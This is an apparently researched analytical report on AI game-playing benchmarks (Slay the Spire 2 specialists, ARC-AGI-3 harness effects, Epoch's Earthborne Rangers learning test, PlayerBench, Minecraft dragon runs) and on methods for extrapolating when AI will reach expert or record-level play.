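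A lot of practice isn't enough by itself either. Chen and Xie's agents trained on 1.0 to 1.8 billion decisions per character, about as many as most of AlphaDefect's networks used, and won 8% of runs at Ascension 10 on an earlier version of the game. In *Balatro*, another single-player card game, a specialist trained in a fast simulator reaches only the third of eight stages on average. Until AlphaDefect appeared, the best reported win rate for a general model at Ascension 10 of the sequel was higher than Spire Mentor or Chen and Xie's agents had achieved with any character.

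Training these specialists took little computing power. AlphaDefect's developers used one or two consumer graphics cards at a time, and each character took between 2 and 11 days. A hobbyist known as 8e9f also reports training Amber Eye, a specialist for the original game, on a home PC. According to Gigazine's *自宅のPCでAIに「Slay the Spire」を1380万回プレイさせたところ最高難度で勝率90％に到達*, Amber Eye played 13.8 million games in about a month and reached a 90% win rate at the highest difficulty, including the hidden boss.

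8e9f based Amber Eye on AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing itself. When rewarded only for winning, Amber Eye lost so often that it learned to predict a loss whatever it did. 8e9f fixed this by also rewarding it for climbing further up the tower and preserving its health. Its first win still took about 460,000 games, or an hour and a half of training. The language model in AgenticSTS won three of its first ten runs, though it played the sequel at the easiest level.

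If the 90% is right, Amber Eye is at or above the level reported for top players and far above the best general model, which scored 20% on the same test. But the figure comes from Amber Eye's developer, and it deserves less confidence than AlphaDefect's until someone else checks it. Such a check could test whether the agent ever has access to hidden information. AlphaDefect's developers found that their search had used the true rewards after fights, which no player could know. Fixing this made little difference, but they had to run thousands of games to find that out.

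### The date depends on the practice allowed

Forecasts about the sequel's Ascension 10 that sound alike would have different answers in late November 2026:

| By now, has it been shown that... | Answer |
|---|---|
| a general model wins more often than people who upload their runs? | Yes, with 35% in October |
| any AI wins 80% with at least one character? | Yes, narrowly, on the developers' own figures |
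| any AI wins 80% with every character? | No; AlphaDefect's lowest rate is 68% |
| a general model wins 80%? | No |

Cotra's 20% forecast about this game belongs with the last row because it required a generic harness, so AlphaDefect's success is irrelevant to it.

A forecaster could separate these cases by limiting practice. A limit of 500 runs, for example, would be generous by human standards but would exclude AlphaDefect and Amber Eye. It would also test whether a model can learn within a few playthroughs. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence of such learning in another game.

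A limit on practice would also have to cover anything the model builds. AI coding assistants, mainly Claude Code, wrote almost all of AlphaDefect's software and ran its training, although a person chose the goals and experiments. Chen and colleagues also cite a project in which language-model agents developed a specialist for the card game *Hearthstone Battlegrounds* that reached the level of top players after about 13 million games. If a general model can train a specialist and let it play, a forecast with no limit on practice becomes a forecast of when someone will ask it to do so.

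Manifold has a market, *LLM agent is able to reliably beat Slay the Spire 2*, on whether a language-model agent will win three consecutive runs at Ascension 0 before the end of 2027. The agent can take notes on its failures and use software that summarizes the game state. It can't reload to retry, and it can use a solver only between runs, to work out general advice. The rules are unclear on whether a trained network like AlphaDefect's would count as a solver.

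A three-win streak is easier to achieve if the agent can keep trying. An agent that wins 60% of its runs has a 22% chance of winning the next three, but about a 70% chance of winning three in a row within ten runs. The market's creator has said that a "reliable" agent should have more than a 75% chance of achieving a streak. If that means winning the next three, the agent needs a win rate of about 91%.

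The market's 42% in May 2026, five months before the SpireClimb results, now looks too low. A model that wins 35% of the time at the sequel's Ascension 10 should win far more often at its easiest level, where Chen and Xie's agents won about 80% despite a much lower rate at the top level. The 98% at Ascension 0 doesn't settle the question because it was in the original game. The main doubts are whether the model would reach 91%, and whether it would do so without writing itself a solver.

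An earlier Manifold market, *Will an AI be able to beat ascension 0*, had a time limit instead. Traders bet on whether an AI could beat the sequel around its release, and the creator wanted an approach that would work within a few days. The market's probability was 25% in July 2025. One participant pointed out that the better programs for the original relied on heavy search and simulation, which nobody could set up that quickly for a new game, and that every language-model approach so far had been terrible. AlphaDefect appeared eight months after the sequel's release. A deadline of a few days would favor general models, which can start playing a new game as soon as someone connects them to it.

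## Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers

A specialist agent gets good at a game by playing it millions of times, and a general model may have been trained on every guide to it. Neither advantage exists for a game missing from the training data. The player has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, or, if it has a rulebook, find a good strategy within a few attempts. General models were very bad at this in the first half of 2026. By the autumn, the best could solve small puzzle games in fewer actions than a typical person, and some had begun to improve with practice at a complicated board game.

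### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small puzzle games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells and on each turn can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so speed doesn't matter. ARC Prize's message to a model begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It explains how to submit an action, but not what the actions do or how to win.

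According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers tried to exclude anything a player could have learned from language, culture or other video games. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things like keys, and green doesn't mean "go". Players can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that solved both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games were probably too similar.

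Each game has several levels. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Anyone can play 25 of the games, but ARC Prize tests models on 55 others that it keeps private. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics.

### Scoring by the number of actions

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. For each level, the human baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that completes the level in a actions scores

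S = min(1.15, h / a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as the baseline gets

(1 + 2 + 3) / 15 × 0.25 = 10%

even though it has finished 60% of the levels. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the score measures how much experience of a game the model needs, not how long it takes or what it costs.

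Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch, scored 0.50%, mostly because it didn't understand the games. Squaring penalizes inefficient play heavily, but slow play alone can't explain a score this low. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so any level it completes earns at least about (1/5)², or 4%. A total of 0.50% therefore means that Opus completed at most about an eighth of the levels, counting later ones more heavily.

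ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level on their first attempt, not that a typical person finishes all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the estimate is plausible because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level. A score of 100% is therefore a demanding standard, since it requires matching a typical *successful* player on every level of every game.

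### From 0.50% to 62.7%, or 99.9%

These scores are for the private games, run with ARC Prize's own harness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports the spring score, and OpenAI cites the July score.

| Time in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

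With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9%. The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model remembers.

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly and found that ARC Prize's harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only its moves and brief visible notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

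ARC Prize tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while its Provider Adapter harness lets the model use its developer's own memory features. Astra got these scores at different settings for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
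| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning made almost no difference with the developer's memory features, but it mattered a lot with the Standard harness. There, Astra surprisingly scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, much of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from losing earlier reasoning rather than from failing to understand the games.

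ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter is closer to how people use the models, and letting a model remember its own thoughts hardly gives it an unfair advantage over a human player. Neither harness contains advice about the games, unlike one that researchers at Duke University built while studying a few of the public games. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another.

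### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it general intelligence

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it didn't win by trying everything. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to solve the games.

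Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, its position, what it is carrying and which way it is facing. In a separate test where it could write code, it built a route-finder for a maze game, added models of the guards and patrols, and wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its software.

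The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games cover a small part of those skills. They are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals. A player has to discover the goal, but the designer has still chosen it, so ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test open-ended goals like those people set themselves in Minecraft.

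Another reason for caution is that Astra may have trained on games similar to the private ones, although it is unlikely to have memorized their solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could generate huge numbers of similar games and train a model on them, which would make the private games much more familiar to the model. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with its two earlier benchmarks of static puzzles. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colors, although nobody had told it the code. ARC Prize's account of the Astra results doesn't mention checking for such training.

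Luo and colleagues report that ARC Prize has since tested Claude Fable 5.2 too. Astra has already scored 99.9%, so newer models can show clear gains only by scoring higher on the Standard harness or by costing less.

### Does practice help?

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a player understands a new game, but people also get better at a game after they understand the rules. Epoch AI tests for this later improvement with *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game in which the player explores a wilderness, mostly by playing cards. Epoch chose it because it requires very little visual or spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorized good strategies. Epoch regards learning such a game as a rough proxy for learning on the job.

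Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current test. A model gets the rulebook and plays the first five days of the game's campaign ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and the model's score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it achieves in the better of the last two. The model is told at the start how it will be scored, but it has to discover the objectives itself. It can carry lessons forward only in its notes and in the summaries that compaction produces.

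Playing well depends heavily on managing "fatigue". Each player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Enemies and obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the deck, so a careless player has less time to achieve anything. Epoch's figures fit the formula

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + f)

where f is the number of cards lost to fatigue per round. The 1 is presumably the card that a player draws each round.

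| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that models hardly improved over 30 playthroughs. They stayed far below an experienced human who had achieved 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

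The models also experimented very little, which is odd given that most of their games didn't count. There are 32 basic types of deck, and the choice of deck can double the best achievable score, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as some older models.

Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide by an experienced player, and they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. This suggests poor notes were only part of the problem, since the models also made poor use of good advice. But a later guide with more specific steps helped more, so the small gain was partly due to flaws in the original guide.

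### Thirteen people and one powerful card

The July comparison relied on one expert's memory of their own play, so Epoch ran a proper human study from 15 July to 15 August. It recruited 15 people through the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks. Two dropped out early. Epoch paid participants $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives and another 25% for reaching 15. They played through a text interface with the same game engine the models used. Like the models, they had ten playthroughs, but they could stop earlier if they named their two scored games in advance. The best participant achieved all 21 objectives.

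These 13 people were not a random sample, and some had played the game before. They were paid well and had enough time for ten playthroughs, so they were closer to keen hobbyists than to the people in the study by Ying and colleagues, who spent two minutes on each game. That makes them a better reference point for expert play, although the sample is small.

GPT-6 Astra then scored much higher than any earlier model, largely because of one card that let it avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and traveling efficiently. Earlier models had used the card too, but none had worked out how powerful it was. Epoch banned the card on 22 September. The ban did not significantly change the scores of several other leading models tested.

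Epoch imposed the ban because it wants to measure learning across the whole game rather than whether a model can find "one weird trick", which is sensible for a benchmark. However, strong players do find overpowered cards in unfamiliar games, and Epoch's best human participant used the same card. Astra's jump was a real discovery, even if it is little evidence of whether Astra had learned to handle fatigue.

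Epoch AI now reports that leading models score above the human median on average and occasionally match the best human. The published Astra score comes from games without the card, while the human players had an advantage because they played before the ban and could use it. Anyone forecasting results on this game would have to specify whether the card is allowed. Epoch plans to test new models both ways but will include only the results with the ban on its leaderboard.

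### Measuring learning separately from skill

A high score doesn't show that a model learned anything during the run, because the model may have played well from the first game. Epoch therefore also runs the test with only two playthroughs, both of which count, and subtracts this score from the ten-playthrough score to get a "learning score". Both versions use the better of two games, so a lucky game helps them equally.

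In July the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3. The gain of 5 is the largest Epoch mentions from several experiments, so it may be partly luck. Even so, gains across several models are decent evidence that AI can now improve at an unfamiliar game by taking notes.

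Whether people improve faster is still unclear. Epoch compared people's first two games with their last two scored games, because a person can't forget what they have learned and start again. This could exaggerate human learning, since the participants knew that their early games didn't count. Epoch reviewed the recordings and saw nobody who wasn't trying in those games.

Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the benchmark, reviewed the first version in July. It called the game test "extremely well constructed" but thought it was a weaker measure of learning. The models had to rely on notes and compaction, and they used their notes badly, leaving contradictions in place and filling pages with anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors suggested that Epoch make the models reorganize their notes regularly, warn them before compaction, give them many more playthroughs and use the same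 compaction method for every model. They also wanted tests without notes or compaction, to show how much each contributed.

Epoch answered the last request with its learning score, which reduces the use of notes and compaction without removing them. It tried 18 playthroughs but stopped because the extra games cost a lot and changed little. It rejected the other suggestions, mostly because it considers organizing notes and handling compaction part of the ability it wants to measure. It also wanted each model to use the compaction method its customers would use. But it accepted that the benchmark probably understates how much models can learn.

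The auditors' concern matters for forecasting because changing only the point at which compaction starts raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Those changes are equal to about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, as much as most of the learning gains measured in October. EBR-bench is good evidence of how well models learn with ordinary memory tools, but it gives only a lower bound on what is feasible, because a determined team could build better tools.

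### Ordinary games on a first attempt

ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench test learning in unusual games, but other researchers have tested models on large numbers of more ordinary ones. Ying and colleagues' AI GameStore contains 100 games based on the Apple App Store and Steam charts, and the best model reached 8.5% of the human median. The models received a description of each game and its controls, and the harness paused the game every second so that they could choose their next actions.

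The 8.5% doesn't mean that a model played every game 8.5% as well as a person. On 30% to 40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median. On most of the others, they reached 10% to 30%. Ying and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives great weight to near-total failures, and counted any score below 1% as 1%. A hypothetical model that scores 1% on 35 games and 30% on the other 65 gets

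1^0.35 × 30^0.65 ≈ 9.1%

while its ordinary average is about 20%. The models did worst on games that require memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. They did little better on puzzles and turn-based games than on the rest, so slow reactions can't explain most of the gap.

Those models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a benchmark it introduced, PlayerBench, which has 287 tasks in 50 downloadable web games. A program reads the game state to measure how far a player gets towards each goal ("progress") and whether they complete it. Fifteen first-time participants provided the human results.

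| Player | Average progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 69.4% | 51.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.7% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.0% | 41.1% |
| Game2Player-9B | 31.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.3% | 5.2% |

GPT-6.1 Sol's progress equals Astra's Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 only by coincidence, since the two scales are unrelated. The best models got almost as far as the people on average but completed clearly fewer tasks. The models had an advantage because the games paused while they chose each action, whereas the people played in real time. On the other hand, the study didn't include GPT-6 Astra.

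Human beginners completed 76.5% of the easy tasks and 11.8% of the very hard ones. On GameWorld, the older set of browser games, the best model in the same study completed just under half of the tasks, while the one novice tested on that benchmark completed 55.3%.

PlayerBench's games are known to be unfamiliar only to Game2Player-9B. Jiang and colleagues made this small model by training Qwen3.5-9B on recordings from 518 games, none of them among the 50 test games. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows whether their models had seen the test games, some of which, such as *Kingdom Rush*, are well known. Game2Player-9B's progress is therefore cleaner evidence that skill can transfer to new games, though the model gained that skill through further training, not by practising the test games.

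### How long "AI can't learn new games" lasted

At the beginning of July 2026, three strong results supported the claim that AI can't learn new games: the 8.5% score on AI GameStore, scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and Epoch's flat learning curves. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed below 1% for at most about four months after its launch, since GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% by late July. Epoch's finding was out of date by October, three months after it appeared. The AI GameStore figure still describes the models that Ying and colleagues tested, but is no longer a reasonable estimate of what the best models can do.

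A weaker version of the claim still holds. Models on PlayerBench complete fewer tasks than first-time human players, even with the games paused. Speed remains a serious problem, as Astra's results in Aggarwal and Welleck's real-time games showed. Models also depend heavily on what their harness lets them remember. Over ten playthroughs of *Earthborne Rangers*, they usually gain only a few objectives.

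PlayerBench is also the closest test here of the random-game milestone in the 2016 expert survey, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it by late 2028. About two years before that date, the best models' progress scores are within seven points of the human players'. But PlayerBench leaves out multiplayer games and large commercial games, many of which would count towards the milestone because the survey specified "including difficult ones".

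## Extrapolating from game results to a date

To estimate when AI will reach the next milestone, a forecaster can start with how long it took to reach earlier ones. The table below lists each game's first completion or strong result, then its first expert-level and record-level results. An empty cell means none of the results above qualifies.

| Game and player | First completion or strong result | Expert level | Record level | Conditions | Months between |
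|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, specialist | December 2018: beat two professionals | Summer 2019: top 0.2% of ranked players | | Game data; camera and action cap only in 2019 | About 8 |
| Dota 2, specialist | August 2018: beat five strong players | October 2018: beat a professional team 3–0 | April 2019: beat the world champions | Game data; 17 of 117 heroes in the last match | 2, then 6 |
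| Minecraft diamond, specialist | 2020: found in about 0.1% of attempts | | | Simplified controls | |
| Minecraft dragon, general model | September 2026: killed it in about 3 hours | | | Game data; 37 ready-made tools | |
| Pokémon, general model | May 2025: finished *Pokémon Blue* | | | Map data; agents for routes and puzzles | |
| Slay the Spire 2, general model | October 2026: won 35% at Ascension 10 | | | Computer-use harness | |
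| Slay the Spire 2, specialist | November 2026: won 73% at Ascension 10 | November 2026: won 80% with one character | | Game data; search in some fights | 0 |
| ARC-AGI-3, general model | September 2026: scored 62.7% | | | Standard harness; first-time human players | |

StarCraft II and Dota 2 each took about eight months to go from the first strong result to the last one in their row. Eight months is unreliable as a rule of thumb because a gap's length is known only after a system closes it, so the average leaves out slow cases. Pokémon's gap, for example, has already been open for 18 months. The conditions AlphaStar played under also changed between its first and last results.

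Some cells are empty because of how a benchmark compares AI with humans. For example, ARC-AGI-3's human baseline comes from first-time players, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an AI plays at an expert level.

### Fitting a curve to scores

The most direct way to get a date is to extrapolate the trend in scores. This assumes that the scores are comparable and that progress will keep following the fitted curve.

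Percentage scores are hard to extrapolate because they can't go below 0 or above 100. A score often stays near zero for a long time, rises quickly and then levels off, forming an S-curve. A straight line through the early, flat part predicts a date that is far too late. Forecasters can reduce this error by converting each score p, expressed as a fraction, to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns a standard S-curve into a straight line.

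On ARC-AGI-3, the choice makes a difference of more than two years. The best scores with ARC Prize's own harness were 0.50% in March 2026 and 7.8% in July. Someone extrapolating from those two scores to 62.7%, which GPT-6 Astra reached in September, would have got these dates:

- Straight line: (62.7 − 7.8) / 1.8 points per month ≈ 30 months, or January 2029
- Log-odds: (0.52 + 2.47) / 0.71 per month ≈ 4.2 months, or November 2026

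The log-odds extrapolation came much closer but still predicted a wait twice as long as the actual one. Two points are also too few to tell whether the scores follow this kind of curve.

Changing the harness can affect the forecast more than the choice of curve. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. On the log-odds scale, that gap equals about nine months of progress at the rate seen from March to July.

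Even a single benchmark's chart can mix scores measured in different ways. Epoch AI changed its method for *Earthborne Rangers* three times between 27 July and 22 September 2026. The first change replaced an average over the last playthroughs with the better of the last two, which tends to raise scores. Models that Epoch didn't retest kept their old scores, which it warns aren't directly comparable with the new ones. Part of any rise on the chart could therefore come from the new scoring rule.

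### Borrowing the time from another game

Another approach is to measure how long AI took to cross the human range in an earlier game and add that time to the date when AI reached the bottom of the range in a new one. This assumes that the two games have similar human ranges and attract similar effort.

Korzekwa's dates for AI's rise from beginner to professional at StarCraft are 20 years apart, while OpenAI Five took eight months to get from beating strong players to beating the world champions. Adding these figures to the first dragon kill in September 2026 gives very different dates for record-level Minecraft:

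- With OpenAI Five's eight months: May 2027
- With StarCraft's 20 years: September 2046

Neither comparison is a good match, because OpenAI Five was already well above beginner level at the start of its eight months, and StarCraft's 20 years include a long period before any large laboratory worked on the game.

The end of the range is unclear too. Korzekwa calls it "high professional human level" in his summary but superhuman in his table. It is marked by the defeat of MaNa, a professional who seems to have finished 13th in the 2018 StarCraft II circuit. To estimate when AI will beat the champion, a forecaster would have to add an unknown number of years to this crossing time.

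### Predicting scores from general capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A forecaster can plot models' scores in a game against the index, find the index value at which the trend reaches the target score, and estimate when the best model will reach it.

According to Epoch AI, the best index score has risen by 14 points per year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared. Models without this kind of reasoning have improved by 6 points per year. Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 in June 2026. If a game's trend line reached expert level at 176.5, 14 points above Fable's score, the forecast would be June 2027 at the faster rate and October 2028 at the slower one. Fable's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from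 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval equals about five and a half months of progress at the faster rate.

The method assumes that skill at the game rises with general capability and that the index keeps rising at the same rate. Some evidence supports the first assumption. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 have similar index scores (161.1 and 161.6), and with the best memory system they reached almost the same number of Minecraft milestones in three test worlds. But Astra's lead over both almost disappeared without lasting memory, so the forecaster also has to know which harness the future model will use.

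The index is also a poor guide to future scores in a game while current scores are near zero. Claude Opus 4.6 has an index score of 155.0 and scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, while GPT-5.5 has an index score of 158.7 and scored 0.43%. A forecaster could not have predicted from those results that GPT-5.6 Sol, only 2.4 index points above GPT-5.5, would score 7.8%.

The index's own trend can break as well. The best score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3 points per year. At that rate, AI would have reached 150 in early 2031, but GPT-5 reached it in August 2025, after developers had started building reasoning models.

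Epoch AI plots *Earthborne Rangers* scores against the index, alongside each model's score as predicted from the index. The plot shows which models play better or worse than their general ability suggests, but it can't be used to predict a discovery like Astra's use of one overpowered card. The index is also irrelevant to specialist agents such as AlphaDefect, which has no general ability worth measuring but wins far more often at *Slay the Spire 2* than any general model.

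### The power law in speedrun records

AI benchmarks usually provide only a handful of records to fit a curve to, while speedrunning provides hundreds. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) studies every category with at least 50 world records among the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com, a total of 1,731 records in 25 categories.

They found that improvements shrink in a regular way as records accumulate. If R_t is the t-th record in a category, then typically

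ln(R_t / R_{t+1}) = A × t^β

A fit to the first 50 records in each category gives an A of about 0.083 and a β of about −0.93. The median improvement is therefore about 8% after the first record, 1% after the tenth and 0.2% after the fiftieth. The middle 95% of individual improvements spans a factor of about 50. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that an improvement ten times larger than recent ones happens about once in 50 records.

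The model was tested by fitting it to the first ten records in each category and predicting the size of the 1,481 improvements that followed. The average error was 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for always predicting no improvement. A simple model of the waiting time between records was then added to forecast records eight weeks ahead. On a measure that penalizes large misses more heavily, the error of these forecasts was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for predicting no change.

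The gain is real but modest, and it covers only eight weeks. The power law is also based on the number of records instead of months, so it can't give a date without the second model. A few categories switched suddenly from slow to fast progress. Forecasters of AI records would most want to predict such switches, but they were too rare for Erdil and Sevilla to model.

The data also can't show whether there is a limit to how fast people can finish a game. In the formula, times approach a floor above zero if β is below −1 and keep falling towards zero otherwise. The estimates for different categories are too close to −1 to tell these cases apart. Finishing a game always takes some time, so the formula must eventually fail if β stays above −1.

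Erdil and Sevilla also applied a similar model to machine learning benchmarks. It predicted the latest improvement on 254 benchmarks with an error of 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for predicting no improvement. A model in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%, so the data don't establish that benchmark improvements follow a power law. Improvements shrank more slowly than in speedrunning, which Erdil and Sevilla interpret as a sign that the benchmarks were far from their limits. Epoch AI's summary of the study, *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, calls the study's evidence on AI progress tentative. The benchmark data also end in November 2021, so they predate all the general models discussed here.

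### The human record keeps falling

The human record in Minecraft's random-seed category was 9 minutes 36 seconds in April 2021, according to Sportskeeda's *Who holds the speedrun world record in Minecraft?*. By January 2024 it was 7 minutes 1 second, according to Beebom's *Who Holds the Minecraft Speedrun World Record in 2025?*. It has since fallen to 6 minutes 36 seconds. Players cut the record by 27% in the first 33 months and by only 6% in the next 33, which fits the pattern of shrinking improvements.

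The first two times come from the game's own clock. The 2021 run took 11 minutes 9 seconds in real time. A forecast about finishing in under ten minutes would therefore have resolved differently for that run depending on the clock, so the resolution criteria have to specify which clock to use.

### From 27 hours to 6 minutes 36 seconds

The Gemini team's dragon kill took 27.23 hours in October 2026. The number of times that would have to halve to match the human record is

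log₂(27.23 × 3,600 / 396) ≈ log₂(248) ≈ 8

The date then depends on how long each halving takes:

| Assumed halving time | Time until parity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 16 months | February 2028 |
| 4 months | 32 months | June 2029 |
| 7 months | 56 months | June 2031 |

These halving times are assumptions, because one qualifying run isn't enough to estimate a rate of improvement. A forecaster could use a rate from time-horizon studies, but those measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, not how quickly it completes them.

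The falling human record makes little difference to the projected date. With a halving time of four months, parity would come about ten days later if people kept improving at their recent pace, or two months later if they returned to their 2021–2024 pace.

The assumption that every halving takes equally long is much weaker. The agents spent about seven and a half hours in the End before noticing what was healing the dragon. Without that mistake, the run would have taken about 20 hours. If each character had also been running a program all the time instead of 40% of the time, the run would have taken about 8 hours, assuming the programs did just as much per minute. Together, these two changes amount to nearly two halvings, and neither requires better control of the character.

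The other six halvings would have to come mostly from playing faster. Faldor and colleagues report that 22% of the team's programs ended in an error and that bringing blaze powder back from the Nether took more than six hours. A record-length run has room for only about 12 programs of the team's median length, run back to back. Slightly better versions of the same programs won't be enough, and the later halvings will probably be harder than the first two. But a developer who trained a specialist model to carry out the moves could gain several halvings at once.

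The other dragon kills show how easily a change in conditions can outweigh a trend. The first run took about 3 hours, the second 8 minutes 43 seconds, and the third 27 hours. A curve through all three would suggest that AI was getting slower. A curve through the first two, which were five days apart, would have predicted that AI would match the human record about 11 hours after the second run. Neither curve measures progress, because the runs differed in difficulty, help prepared in advance and knowledge of the map.

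New components can also appear unexpectedly. ASCII.jp's *AIがマイクラのラスボスを8分43秒で討伐 「考えるAstra」と「即断するJev」の分業が面白い* (2026) reports that Jev, the fast decision model in the second run, came out five days before Malde published that run. A trend fitted in August could not have included it.

Completion times achieved with game data can overstate progress towards playing with a screen, keyboard and mouse, so a forecast that extrapolates from them could easily be years too early. Astra's 141-hour run through the screen, which Tom's Hardware described, has no completion time, so forecasters can't use it as a starting point for projecting how long halving that time would take.

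### Effort and abandoned projects

All these methods assume that somebody keeps trying. Laboratories often stop once they have a result worth announcing, as DeepMind did with StarCraft and OpenAI did with Dota 2. Beating Dota champions with all the heroes available may have been feasible for most of the seven years since, but nobody has shown it, so a forecast of when it will happen is still unresolved.

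A forecaster can deal with this by estimating two probabilities:

P(shown by the deadline) = P(feasible in time) × P(someone tries and publishes, if feasible)

If there is a 70% chance that the milestone becomes feasible in time and a 40% chance that someone then demonstrates it, the chance of a demonstration is 28%. A forecaster who reports that chance as 70% will be too optimistic, even if they are right about the technology.

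The second probability depends heavily on cost. OpenAI Five needed far more computing than an amateur could pay for, but hobbyists can take on projects as cheap as AlphaDefect or Malde's run even after laboratories have stopped working on a game.

Cheap attempts also make records easier to reach. If a system had a one in 10,000 chance of beating the human record on each run, 10,000 runs would give it a 63% chance of at least one success. At the $0.97 per run that Malde paid in model fees, those runs would cost $9,700. A record set this way would be legitimate, since human speedrunners also discard bad runs, but it would be very weak evidence of reliable skill.

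More attempts alone probably don't explain the human records. If every attempt were a random draw from the same distribution, each record would take about 2.7 times as long to beat as the one before. Erdil and Sevilla found that the waits between records stayed constant or grew slowly. Speedrunners must have made many more attempts, found better methods, or both.

Erdil and Sevilla also considered whether the power law comes from a "resource overhang", meaning that a popular game attracts more effort at first than its difficulty requires. Records would then fall quickly until the surplus ran out. They doubt this explanation because a standard equation linking progress to resources fitted their data poorly. Overhang is still a reason for caution with AI results, because work on a game tends to come in bursts, and the rate of progress during a burst is a bad guide to the years after researchers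 move on.

### Making a defensible forecast

A forecaster can avoid most of these errors with a short procedure:

1. Write the resolution criteria first, with a separate question for each interface, seed rule and human reference point.
2. Use only results that meet those conditions. If there are fewer than three, treat the rate of progress as an assumption and try several values.
3. Use log-odds for percentages and logarithms for completion times, and allow for improvement in the human record.
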